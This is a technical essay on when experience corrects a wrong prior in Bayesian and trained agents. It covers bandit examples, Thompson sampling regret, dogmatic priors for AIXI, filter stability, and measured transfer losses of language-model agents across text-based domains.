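Priors that hardly overlap can still have a modest relative entropy. Two Gaussian priors with the same spread and means six standard deviations apart have a total variation distance of 0.997, which makes the bound 2Hε useless. But their relative entropy is only 18 nats, so over 1,000 predictions the wrong prior adds an average of at most 0.018 nats of log loss per prediction.

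### Perfect predictions with a permanent loss

Now suppose the pulls in the example never end, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one received a pull earlier. Always playing safe is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Trying the risky arm once and then keeping the better arm is worth 10 in the good environment and 4.5 in the bad one. These returns are the same as with ten pulls, so the best policy again switches when the prior probability of the good environment is 1/11.

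An agent with q = 0.05 therefore always plays safe, and its posterior never changes. It predicts every reward correctly, so its log-loss is zero, but in the good environment it will always earn half of what it could.

Running the agent for longer doesn't help, because the decision depends on how much the agent values later rewards. With a discount factor γ, the switch comes at

p* = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

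The agent with q = 0.05 would try the risky arm if γ were above about 0.947. At γ = 0.99, an agent would try it unless its prior were below about 0.01. But for every γ below 1, some positive priors still keep the agent from ever trying the arm and learning from it.

Thompson sampling doesn't get stuck like this, because it has a 0.05 chance of trying the risky arm at each pull until it first does so. Over ten undiscounted pulls in the good environment, it makes 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ = 7.6 safe pulls on average before the first trial. It therefore loses about 3.8, compared with 5 for always playing safe. With unlimited pulls, it makes 19 safe pulls on average before the first trial, which lose 9.5, and it loses nothing after that.

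This protection reduces reward in the bad environment, where Thompson sampling loses 0.2 over ten pulls and always playing safe loses nothing. If the prior of 0.05 is correct, Thompson sampling earns 0.13 less per episode on average than always playing safe.

### How the regret of Thompson sampling depends on the prior

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, work out how much the prior can matter in the smallest nontrivial setting, with two actions and two candidate models of the rewards. Let w be the prior weight on the true model. They study the regret in that model over T steps. In the worst case, it grows as

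- √(T/w) when w is small
- √((1 − w)T) when w is close to 1.

They prove upper and lower bounds with the same dependence on T and w. The upper bounds assume that no reward is more than a fixed factor s times as likely under one model as under the other. Arms that give a reward of 1 with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy this assumption, but the ten-pull example does not, because a single nonzero reward shows which model is true.

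The hard problem for small w is a noisy version of that example. The safe arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 in both models, so pulling it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ in the true model and 1/2 − Δ in the other. The agent needs about 1/Δ² risky pulls to tell the models apart, but at first only a fraction w of its pulls are risky, so learning takes about 1/(wΔ²) pulls. Since each safe pull loses Δ, the total loss is about 1/(wΔ). The loss also can't exceed ΔT. The two are equal when Δ is 1/√(wT), which gives a regret of √(T/w). Liu and Li choose a gap of this size for their lower bound.

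For w close to 1, the safe arm is slightly better than the other arm in the true model, but would be slightly worse if the rival model were true. The agent rarely draws the rival model, so it rarely pulls the other arm, which could refute that model, and a small doubt persists.

The proof of the upper bound uses the inverse of the posterior weight on the true model. This inverse weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. Bayes' rule updates the inverse weight by dividing by the probability of the observation under the true model. Averaging over observations from the true model multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel.

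Suppose the risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.75 in the good environment and 0.25 in the bad one. With a prior of 0.05 on the good environment, the inverse weight is 20. After a payment of 1 it falls to 7.33, and after a payment of 0 it rises to 58. If the environment is good, the average inverse weight after one payment is 0.75 × 7.33 + 0.25 × 58 = 20.

The reciprocal of the posterior weight on the truth is positive and has a constant average, so it can rarely become much larger than that average. The chance that the weight ever falls from w to B is therefore at most B/w. For example, a weight of 0.05 has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.005 through bad luck.

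Liu and Li follow the posterior weight until it rises to 1.5w or falls to B. This takes on the order of 1/(BΔ²) steps, with a loss of at most Δ per step. The weight falls to B with probability at most B/w, and the loss after that is at most ΔT. With B = √(w/T)/Δ, both contributions to the expected loss are of order √(T/w). They then repeat the argument from 1.5w. Each round adds less loss than the one before, so the total has the same order until the weight reaches 1/3, where they use a separate argument.

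Thompson sampling recovers from a poor prior in this setting, since a regret of √(T/w) means the regret per step falls towards zero. However, recovery is much slower than in prediction.

| Prior weight on the truth | Limit on total prediction error, ln(1/w) | Factor in the regret, √(1/w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | 45 |

Other algorithms may not do better than Thompson sampling. The worst-case regret of EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that can use the prior as its starting weights, depends on the prior in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm improves on Thompson sampling for any range of w, at least with two actions and two models. Their lower bounds extend to any countable set of models, but they leave matching upper bounds for larger sets open. Liu and Li also assume nothing about how the models are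 related. In an ordinary bandit with many arms, a uniform prior gives each complete model a tiny weight, but Thompson sampling can have low regret.

### When a small prediction error leaves a constant loss

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, train a sequence model to predict the outcomes of each arm, then let it generate the outcomes that the agent hasn't yet seen. These generated outcomes take the place of posterior samples in Thompson sampling. With A arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret per step is at most

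√(A ln A / 2T) + √(A·D/2),

where D is the model's excess log-loss over a complete sequence of T outcomes from one arm. The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second doesn't unless D shrinks too. For a model that makes exact Bayesian predictions from a wrong prior, D is at most the relative entropy between the priors.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that a constant loss per step can occur. Each arm is labeled "safe" or "risky" with equal probability. Safe arms give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Half of the risky arms give a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other half with probability 1/4. The wrong prior assigns the better kind of risky arm a probability of only 1/T².

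When a safe arm is available, Thompson sampling chooses a risky arm only if it samples the value 3/4 for that arm. The chance of this happening at any point in T steps is at most A/T. The agent therefore almost always chooses the safe arm, even though a risky arm is often better. With two arms, there is a 1/4 chance that one is safe and the other is risky but good. The agent then loses 1/4 per step, so this case alone adds about 1/16 to the average regret per step.

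For T = 1,000, this comes to about 62 over the whole run, while D is at most 3.1 nats, or about 0.003 per outcome. The prediction error is so low because the test uses complete sequences from every arm. A predictor with the wrong prior reverses its assessment of a risky arm after seeing about 13 more successes than failures. The agent could learn the same way, but it never pulls the arm, so it never gets that evidence.

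The prior in this example changes with the horizon T. With a fixed weight of one in a million, Thompson sampling would eventually try the risky arm, and its regret per step would fall. The example is consistent with Liu and Li's lower bound for small w, which assumes at least 1/w steps. Here w = 1/T², so the bound requires at least T² steps, and the agent has only T. The example still rules out any general guarantee that the loss per step goes to zero when prediction error grows slowly.

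### Dogmatic priors

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. It is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment, usually with more weight on those with shorter programs. AIXI is therefore a good test of whether giving the true environment positive weight is enough for experience to correct a wrong prior.

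The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. For predicting computable sequences, this choice changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π and an ordinary prior of the kind AIXI uses. They add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates from π, this environment gives reward 0 forever, which they call "hell". The new prior, a "dogmatic prior", gives weight 1/2 to the added environment and ε/2 to the ordinary prior, so it still gives positive weight to every computable environment.

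As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from departing from π, even if the ordinary part of the prior predicts the maximum return for doing so. An agent that expects more than ε from following π will therefore keep following it. With ε = 0.01, it leaves π only if it expects a return of less than 0.01 from staying.

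The discounted example can show this on a small scale if we add a "trap" environment, where the first risky pull pays 0 and ends all payments. If the prior gives the good environment probability 0.3, the bad one 0.3 and the trap 0.4, trying the risky arm is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 4.35, less than the 5 from playing safe. Without the trap, and with the other two equally likely, a trial would be worth 7.25. The agent therefore plays safe, and because safe pulls look the same in all three environments, nothing it sees can reduce its belief in the trap.

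In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a task where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. The agent still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but not the rewards it would get from following a different one.

Leike and Hutter name two exceptions. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds, because the threat of later punishment has no effect on it. The other is ergodic MDPs, where no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state. There, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually becomes optimal for the true environment if the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

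"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes the machines behind its bad priors as unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine can imitate a standard machine with a short program. The dogmatic machine meets this requirement, since it needs only seven extra bits when ε = 0.01. One can also require that the standard machine can imitate the chosen one with a short program, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

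The original proof requires the ordinary mixture to be one of the environments in the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) removes this requirement by giving every environment its own copy that punishes departures from π, and weighting the copy much more heavily than the original. Leike and Hutter also apply the result to Bayesian agents beyond AIXI, provided the prior can be reweighted freely. They prove that dogmatic priors exist, but not that they are likely in practice. A designer could still produce a mild one by accident, for example by training an agent only in environments that end the episode whenever the agent leaves a demonstrated routine.

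### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting what it knows early on, when it still depends on its prior. One remedy is Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds an exploration component to the Bayesian agent. Its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal prior it starts from. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites Thompson sampling as another way to reduce the problem. (Infra-Bayesian agents, which plan against a set of priors, belong with the methods for limiting the worst loss.)

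Extra exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it believes will probably lose a lot of reward. They also note a weakness in the standard it meets, which compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet this standard easily, because no policy does well there.

The three-environment example shows both effects. Thompson sampling draws the good environment with probability 0.3 at each pull, so it soon tries the risky arm. The table gives the discounted loss in each environment.

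| True environment | Loss from never trying | Loss from Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.4 |
| Trap | 0 | 4.1 |

If the prior is correct, Thompson sampling earns 4.47 on average, compared with 5 for never trying. Exploring does better only if the trap is rarer than the prior implies, and the agent can't safely find that out by itself.

### When the prior excludes the truth

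If the prior gives the true environment zero weight, more data may not even improve the predictions. In this case, Jeon and Van Roy's bound on the average error has an extra term for the gap between the true environment and the best approximation the prior allows. This term often stays above zero no matter how many observations arrive.

As Robert Berk described in 1966, the posterior concentrates, under general conditions, on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy. Those models can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose a risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and a safe arm always pays 0.5, but the agent considers only 0.95 and 0.45 for the risky arm's probability. Both are wrong by 0.25, but failures are so unlikely under 0.95 that each one is strong evidence against it, and the posterior moves towards 0.45. An agent that starts out 99% sure of 0.95 correctly chooses the risky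 arm, but after about 23 pulls it typically finds the two models equally credible. As the evidence for 0.45 grows, the agent switches to the safe arm and loses an average of 0.2 on every later pull.

The agent's choices complicate the matter further, because they determine which of a model's errors show up in the data. The economists Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto have analysed how such agents behave in the long run. A case with three arms shows why their beliefs may never settle. Arms 1 and 2 each pay 1 with probability 0.3, and arm 3 pays 0.5 for certain. The agent considers two models, both correct about arm 3:

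- Model A has arm 1 paying with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with 0.3.
- Model B has arm 1 paying with probability 0.3 and arm 2 with 0.8.

When the agent favours model A, it pulls arm 1. The results fit model B, so it switches to arm 2, where the results fit model A. Whatever its belief, the agent predicts a success rate of at least 55% for one of these two arms, so it never chooses arm 3. It keeps switching between arms 1 and 2 and loses 0.2 per pull indefinitely. Its actual success rate is 30%, but Bayes' rule can only move weight between the two models in its prior.

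### Environments that change

So far the environment has stayed the same throughout. If it changes over time, an agent can recover from a wrong start without informative observations. Suppose that after each pull there is a 0.1 chance that someone replaces the machine with a new one, which is good half the time. An agent that knows this rule but starts at q = 0.05 believes after n safe pulls that its current machine is good with probability

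0.5 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ.

This value is 0.34 after ten pulls. As it approaches one half, the agent gives up almost no immediate reward by trying the risky arm and gains useful information, so it eventually tries that arm.

Control theorists study whether experience corrects a wrong prior under the name filter stability. A filter is the running posterior over a hidden, changing state, and it is stable if the posteriors computed from a wrong prior and from the correct one eventually merge. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, list two ways this can happen. The state's distribution may stop depending on where it started, or the observations may reveal the state.

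Their own condition mainly uses the first. It relies on the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the outcome of a random step depends on where the step begins. For every pair of starting states, one adds up the overlap between the two distributions of outcomes, and the smallest overlap is the coefficient. It is 1 if the starting state makes no difference and 0 if some pair of states has no outcomes in common. Let δₛ be the coefficient for the change of state and δₒ the one for the observations. The expected distance between the two posteriors then shrinks by at least a factor of

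(1 − δₛ)(2 − δₒ)

at each step, if this number is below 1.

The first factor represents forgetting. The second is needed because an observation can increase the average distance between two posteriors, even when both are computed correctly with Bayes' rule. In a three-state example from McDonald and Yüksel, a single observation increases the expected distance by 24%.

If the agent's actions affect the state, using the lowest δₛ across actions makes the result hold for every policy. If the replacement probability in the example were 0.6, the factor would be at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, whichever arms the agent pulled. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It does not count informative observations in the agent's favor, so it can fail even when the agent sees the state directly and corrects its belief at once.

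For a fixed hidden environment, δₛ is 0 and the factor is at least 1, so the condition cannot hold. Whether the wrong prior is corrected then depends entirely on the observations, and therefore on the agent's actions. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* also warns that stability results for systems without control don't directly apply to controlled systems, because a policy may depend on past observations in arbitrary ways.

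Filter stability also requires the wrong prior to give positive weight wherever the true one does. Stability corrects only the starting belief, so an agent with the wrong replacement probability keeps that error. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) shows that when stability holds, an agent can perform nearly optimally with only a recent window of observations and actions, because the belief it held before the window soon stops mattering.

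### A checklist

Four checks help to judge whether experience will correct the prior of a particular policy:

- Support. List the environments that could plausibly occur and find the prior weight w of each. For a trained network, check whether training ever produced such an environment. If w is zero, find out which of the remaining models fits best and what the agent would do if it believed that model.
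- Informative actions. Run the policy in the environment of concern and add up the evidence that its own actions produce, as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between that environment and its rival. With two environments, the posterior reaches one half when this total reaches ln((1 − w)/w), or 2.9 nats for w = 0.05. The always-safe policy produces none. Accurate predictions on data that someone else collected do not settle this question.
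- Horizon. Thompson sampling takes about 1/w steps to draw the true environment for the first time, and noisy rewards require many such draws. Compare this with the length of an episode. For a Bayes-optimal agent with discounting, use 1/(1 − γ) instead of the total running time. If the episode is too short for learning, the bounds based on the distance between priors are a better guide.
- Reversibility. Check whether the agent can still use what it learns after a failed trial. If one trial can end all payments, more exploration may cost more than the wrong prior does. The information then has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator or records of machines that have already failed.

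## Measuring the loss in trained agents

The mismatch loss is the difference between the best average return possible under a distribution of environments and the trained network's average return under the same distribution. The network's return is easy to measure, but the best possible return usually requires a good estimate, because the Bayes-optimal policy can't be computed in most practical problems. Measuring the loss this way doesn't require knowing the network's prior, which isn't written down explicitly.

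### The train-by-test matrix

The usual design trains one agent per distribution and tests every agent on every distribution:

1. Choose distributions β₁, …, βₙ and train one agent on each, with the same network, algorithm and amount of training.
2. Freeze the weights and run every agent on fresh environments from every distribution. Let S(i, j) be the average return of the agent trained on βᵢ and tested on βⱼ.
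3. In each column j, find the highest score and subtract S(i, j) from it. The difference is the estimated loss of agent i on βⱼ.

The following scores are invented. They show what three networks trained on the ten-pull example might earn, with the estimated loss in brackets.

| Trained at | Tested at p = 0.05 | Tested at p = 0.5 | Tested at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | 5.00 (0) | 5.00 (2.00) | 5.00 (4.91) |
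| p = 0.5 | 4.66 (0.34) | 7.00 (0) | 9.55 (0.36) |
| p = 0.99 | 1.45 (3.55) | 5.50 (1.50) | 9.91 (0) |

The network trained at p = 0.5 earns 9.55 in the last column and 4.66 in the first, but its loss is almost the same in both. When p = 0.05, as in the first column, few machines are good, so no agent can earn much more than 5. Comparing returns along a row therefore mixes the effect of the prior with the difficulty of the test, which is the same for every agent within a column.

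In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to buy items on a simulated shopping site, using only tasks that were easy for the untrained model. The trained model scored 88.1 on easy test tasks and 77.5 on hard ones, a drop of 10.6 points. A model trained on hard tasks scored 81.4 on the hard ones, so the choice of training tasks explains about 4 points of the drop, and difficulty explains the rest.

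### What stands in for the optimum

In small problems, the comparator can be an exact solution, as in the bandits Mikulik and colleagues used to check their networks. In larger problems, it is usually a specialist, an agent trained on the test distribution. A safer choice is the best known policy, the highest scorer among the specialists, the other trained agents and any hand-designed algorithms.

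The best known policy can't earn more on average than the Bayes-optimal one, so the gap between its average return and the agent's is a lower limit on the agent's loss, apart from sampling error. The gap between the agent and an oracle that knows the environment is an upper limit. In the invented table, the network trained at p = 0.05 earns 5.00 at p = 0.5, where the best known policy earns 7.00 and the oracle earns 7.50. The loss is therefore between 2.00 and 2.50, and its exact value is 2.25.

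If the specialist falls short of the optimum by δ, the estimated loss is too low by exactly δ. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It solved 48.5% of puzzles after 150 training steps and 80.4% after 300. The same starting model, trained on household tasks instead, solved 14.0%. The household agent's estimated loss on Sokoban is therefore 34.5 percentage points when compared with the 150-step specialist and 66.4 when compared with the 300-step specialist.

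An agent trained on other environments sometimes beats the specialist on the specialist's own environments. On easy questions in a search task, Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored 85.8 after training on easy questions and 93.3 after training on hard ones. Measured against the specialist, the model trained on hard questions would have a loss of −7.5, but a true mismatch loss can't be negative. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a related effect in theory, showing that training on the test distribution is not always optimal for a simplified, linear kind of transformer that makes predictions.

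Sampling error can inflate the estimated loss, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five equally good agents each have a standard error of 2 points, the best of their five scores will on average exceed their true level by 2.3 points, and the agents will on average seem to have lost that much. Choosing the agent used for comparison on one set of episodes and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

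### Separating a wrong prior from a badly trained network

A network's loss has two sources. Let π₀ be the exact Bayes-optimal policy for the training distribution and π̂ the network. Then

R(π̂, β) = [U*(β) − U(π₀, β)] + [U(π₀, β) − U(π̂, β)].

The first bracket is the loss from the wrong prior. The second is the loss because the network doesn't act as its prior implies.

The last row of the invented table shows why a test on the training distribution can miss the second kind. This network earns 10 on good machines and 1 on bad ones. The exact policy for p = 0.99, which tries the risky arm once and then keeps the better arm, earns 10 and 4.5. The network loses 3.5 on every bad machine, perhaps because training included too few failures for it to learn how to respond to them. This lowers its average return by only 0.035 at p = 0.99 but by 3.325 at p = 0.05, where the wrong prior lowers it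 by only 0.225.

The second bracket can also be negative. The exact policy for p = 0.05 never tries the risky arm. Suppose a network trained at p = 0.05 accidentally tries that arm with probability 0.02 on each pull until it has tried it once, then keeps the better arm. These accidental pulls reduce its reward by about 0.06 per episode at p = 0.05 but increase it by about 0.21 at p = 0.5.

When no exact policy is available, a designer can train the network for longer, or train a larger one, on the same distribution. The exact policy for that distribution stays the same, so any change in scores on other environments comes from the network. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) discusses apparent departures from Bayesian prediction when a problem is too hard for a transformer or the transformer's capacity is limited. In small tasks, the designer can compare the network with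 the exact agent by running both in the same environments. Mikulik and colleagues show three such episodes in which networks trained on 20 steps kept behaving almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent for 30 steps, though three episodes are only an illustration.

A third approach uses a problem in which the exact policy loses nothing when the prior is wrong, so any loss comes from training. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses an agent that sees which of two contexts it is in and then picks one of two actions. Because the agent sees the context, it can respond correctly however often each one occurs. The paper proves that an agent trained with REINFORCE, a standard method, learns to use the context if the two contexts are balanced enough in training. If one is too common, the agent learns to prefer the action that is usually right in both contexts, and it does poorly when the mix changes.

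### Language-model agents in unfamiliar domains

Xi and colleagues tested language-model agents on every pairing of training and test domain, using five text-based domains: a shopping site (WebShop), questions answered with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting in Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). Each domain contains many tasks, so it corresponds to a distribution over environments. They trained one agent per domain by reinforcement learning, and the agents attempted each test task eight times. The table shows the losses calculated from their scores for the 7B model, in points out of 100.

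| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0 | 12.8 | 40.1 | 67.9 | 9.6 |
| SearchQA | 39.4 | 0 | 45.6 | 75.3 | 8.5 |
| TextCraft | 48.2 | 13.9 | 0 | 60.5 | 10.8 |
| ALFWorld | 52.2 | 16.5 | 44.8 | 0 | 15.9 |
| BabyAI | 76.3 | 16.7 | 41.6 | 63.9 | 0 |
| No training | 57.9 | 14.9 | 47.3 | 65.4 | 21.8 |

The specialist scores highest in every column, and the average loss outside an agent's own domain is 38 points. Comparing one agent's raw scores across domains would give a very different result. The SearchQA agent scores 80.3 on BabyAI and only 46.1 on SearchQA, so it seems to do better in the domain it wasn't trained on.

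Xi and colleagues instead report the change from the untrained model. Training in one domain raised the 7B model's scores in the others by 3.4 points on average, which they describe as modest positive transfer. Both readings are correct, because an agent can improve slightly on an untrained model and still be far below a specialist.

Most of this loss probably comes from poor generalisation, because the agents can tell which domain they are in. A single policy could then, in principle, act well in all five, just as an agent that sees its starting state can be optimal for every starting distribution. An experiment by Xi and colleagues supports this. After they trained the WebShop agent further on TextCraft, it scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft. The separate specialists had scored 86.5 and 80.9, so doing well in one domain did not require giving up much in the other.

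The BabyAI agent's 76-point loss on WebShop also has a plausible explanation. Xi and colleagues believe that the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. But the explanation is incomplete, since the same training raised the 3B model's score from 15.3 to 28.4. Testing each task eight times reduces the noise in the scores but does not show how much they would vary between training runs.

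Liu and colleagues found that training an agent in one domain usually lowered its scores in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of four domains at a time: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the last four saved versions of each agent. Because the original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, they started from two partly trained versions. One had been trained for 20 steps on WebShop, and the other had learned from examples in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Training lowered the WebShop-trained version's scores in four of six combinations of training and test domains, and the other version's scores in all 12.

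The two studies share WebShop and ALFWorld, so one can compare them directly.

| Starting model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Specialist | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ALFWorld | WebShop | 28.6 | 34.3 | 86.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 8B, first start | ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 58.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 8B, second start | ALFWorld | WebShop | 38.3 | 30.5 | 67.0 | 36.5 |
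| Qwen2.5 7B | WebShop | ALFWorld | 26.6 | 24.1 | 92.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 8B, first start | WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 | 73.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 8B, second start | WebShop | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 17.0 | 82.5 | 65.5 |

The studies differ on whether training on ALFWorld improves or worsens performance on WebShop, but in all of them the trained agent does far worse than a specialist. The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. Both Llama versions had already learned something about WebShop that later training could erase, while the Qwen model had not been trained on WebShop. This doesn't explain why the first Llama version also got much worse at ALFWorld, which it had never been trained on.

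The WebShop scores are not fully comparable, because Xi and colleagues give partial credit while Liu and colleagues count only complete successes. They also print two values for the ALFWorld agents on WebShop. The table uses the higher values, and the lower ones, 10.8 and 17.8, would raise the losses to 47.2 and 49.2.

Another experiment allows a rough correction for difficulty without a full matrix. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a 1.5B model trained on ALFWorld succeeded on 66.7% of unseen ALFWorld tasks but 5.7% of WebShop tasks, a drop of 61 points. A separate comparison in the paper reports 60.6% for this training method on WebShop. If that figure comes from the same model, difficulty explains about 6 points of the drop, and the loss is about 55 points.

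The language models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may generalise better, so the sizes of these losses may not apply to them.

### In-context agents and shifted bandits

In-context reinforcement learning trains a sequence model, usually a transformer, to choose actions based on a record of past interactions, without further weight updates. One common method, Algorithm Distillation, trains the model to imitate the learning histories of another reinforcement learning algorithm, from early mistakes to later success. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), trains it to predict the best action from a set of interactions with the current environment.

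*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in a cooking game where an agent must cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. In one test, the training partners had learned by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules. The other test used unfamiliar kitchen layouts. In both tests, the agents often scored below a random baseline and did not clearly improve as they gained experience with a partner.

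The random baseline plays the same game, so difficulty can't explain why the agents score below it. The cause could still be either the prior or the training, because even an exact Bayesian agent with a wrong prior can do worse than chance. In the good environment of the ten-pull example, an agent whose prior leads it to always play safe earns 5, while choosing arms at random earns 7.5 on average. Measuring the loss would require an agent trained with rule-following partners, and dividing it between the prior and the training would require an exact solution or a much better-trained network.

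Results in bandits are more favourable. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on five-armed bandits with either normally distributed rewards or rewards of 0 and 1, then tested them on both kinds. Thompson sampling and UCB, an algorithm that favours arms whose value is still uncertain, faced the same tests, so comparing the models with them controls for difficulty. The trained models performed about as well as the two algorithms, including on episodes six times longer than the 50 pulls used in training. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred between the two kinds of bandit more reliably than those trained on examples of UCB's choices.

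In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models rewarded for imitating UCB often earned more than UCB did, by exploring less. A model that matches UCB may therefore still have mismatch loss. Trained models were also more likely than untrained ones to give up on exploration too early and fail badly. The averages didn't show this, and mismatch loss wouldn't either, because it is an average too. A designer who cares about rare failures needs to look at the spread of returns in each cell of the matrix as well as the mean.

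Other results on simple bandits are harder to reconcile. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) reports that decision-pretrained transformers (DPTs) trained on biased data pick up misleading correlations and do well on the training distribution but fail to transfer. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the best arms in the test were the opposite of those in training, yet the agent still improved as it gathered experience.

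These findings are compatible, because a policy can improve during an episode and still lose a lot. Thompson sampling with a prior of 0.05 also improves over ten pulls of a good machine, yet it loses about 3.8 over those pulls. Comparing the two results properly would require the returns of specialists on the same bandits.

There are stronger guarantees for prediction. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) studies transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks and tested on a different distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the training one. This excludes tests with tasks that had zero probability in training, because the divergence is then infinite. The paper proves that even a predictor that knew the test distribution could not reduce its error at a faster rate than these transformers do. The result resembles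 a bound on mismatch loss, but it concerns the rate at which error falls and not the size of the error. It also doesn't cover agents whose actions determine what they observe.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a good experimental design for prediction tasks. It trains transformers on distributions with light or heavy tails and tests them all on the same shifted tasks, so differences in test difficulty cannot affect the comparison.

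### Earlier experiments on shifted distributions

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on five-armed bandits whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, then tested it on 200 bandits at each of several other noise levels. Its regret after 500 pulls remained competitive with that of standard algorithms on the same bandits.

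Changing the data given to the agent produced a clearer loss. In this test, the agent receives a fixed record of earlier pulls and must pick one arm. If an expert produced part of the record, the arm that appears most often is probably good. A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) trained on records with many expert choices used this clue and did better on such records than a DPT trained on mostly random choices. The second DPT continued to behave like Thompson sampling, which doesn't treat frequent selection of an arm as evidence that the arm is good.

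Lee and colleagues also prove that a perfectly trained DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling, with the training distribution as its prior. (If an episode has more than one step, this requires a slight change to the training.) They then bound its regret on a new distribution. Suppose that no environment is more than C times as likely in the test as in training. Regret is never negative, so its average under the test distribution is at most C times its average under the training distribution. This step works for any fixed policy:

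L(π, β) ≤ C · L(π, β₀).

For a design prior of 0.05 and a true p of 0.5, C is 10. The always-safe policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.25 under its design prior, so the bound at p = 0.5 is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The policy's actual Bayesian regret at p = 0.5 is also 2.5, of which 2.25 is mismatch loss. If the test includes an environment that training left out, C is infinite and the bound gives no information.

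*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) has the earliest full matrix among these experiments, reporting the regret of every agent on every distribution. The agents were recurrent networks trained on two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and episodes of 100 pulls. In one distribution, the two success probabilities were independent. In the other four, they always added up to 1. The easy version used 0.1 and 0.9, the medium 0.25 and 0.75, and the hard 0.4 and 0.6, while the uniform version allowed any values with that sum.

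Agents trained on independent arms did worse on linked arms than agents trained on linked arms, and vice versa. A wrong prior should have this effect. For example, an agent that assumes linked arms treats every success on one arm as evidence against the other. If the arms are in fact independent and succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the agent may settle on the 0.6 arm and lose an average of 0.3 per pull.

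The results within the four linked distributions need a different explanation. Agents trained on the easy or medium version did as well on the hard version as the hard specialist, or even slightly better. The hard specialist did relatively poorly on the other three. But the Bayes-optimal policy is the same for all four:

- A success on one arm is exactly as informative as a failure on the other, so both arms provide the same information and the agent has no reason to explore.
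- The agent should therefore always pull the arm that currently looks better.
- All four distributions treat the two arms symmetrically. The better-looking arm is thus the one with more evidence in its favour, counting its own successes and the other arm's failures.

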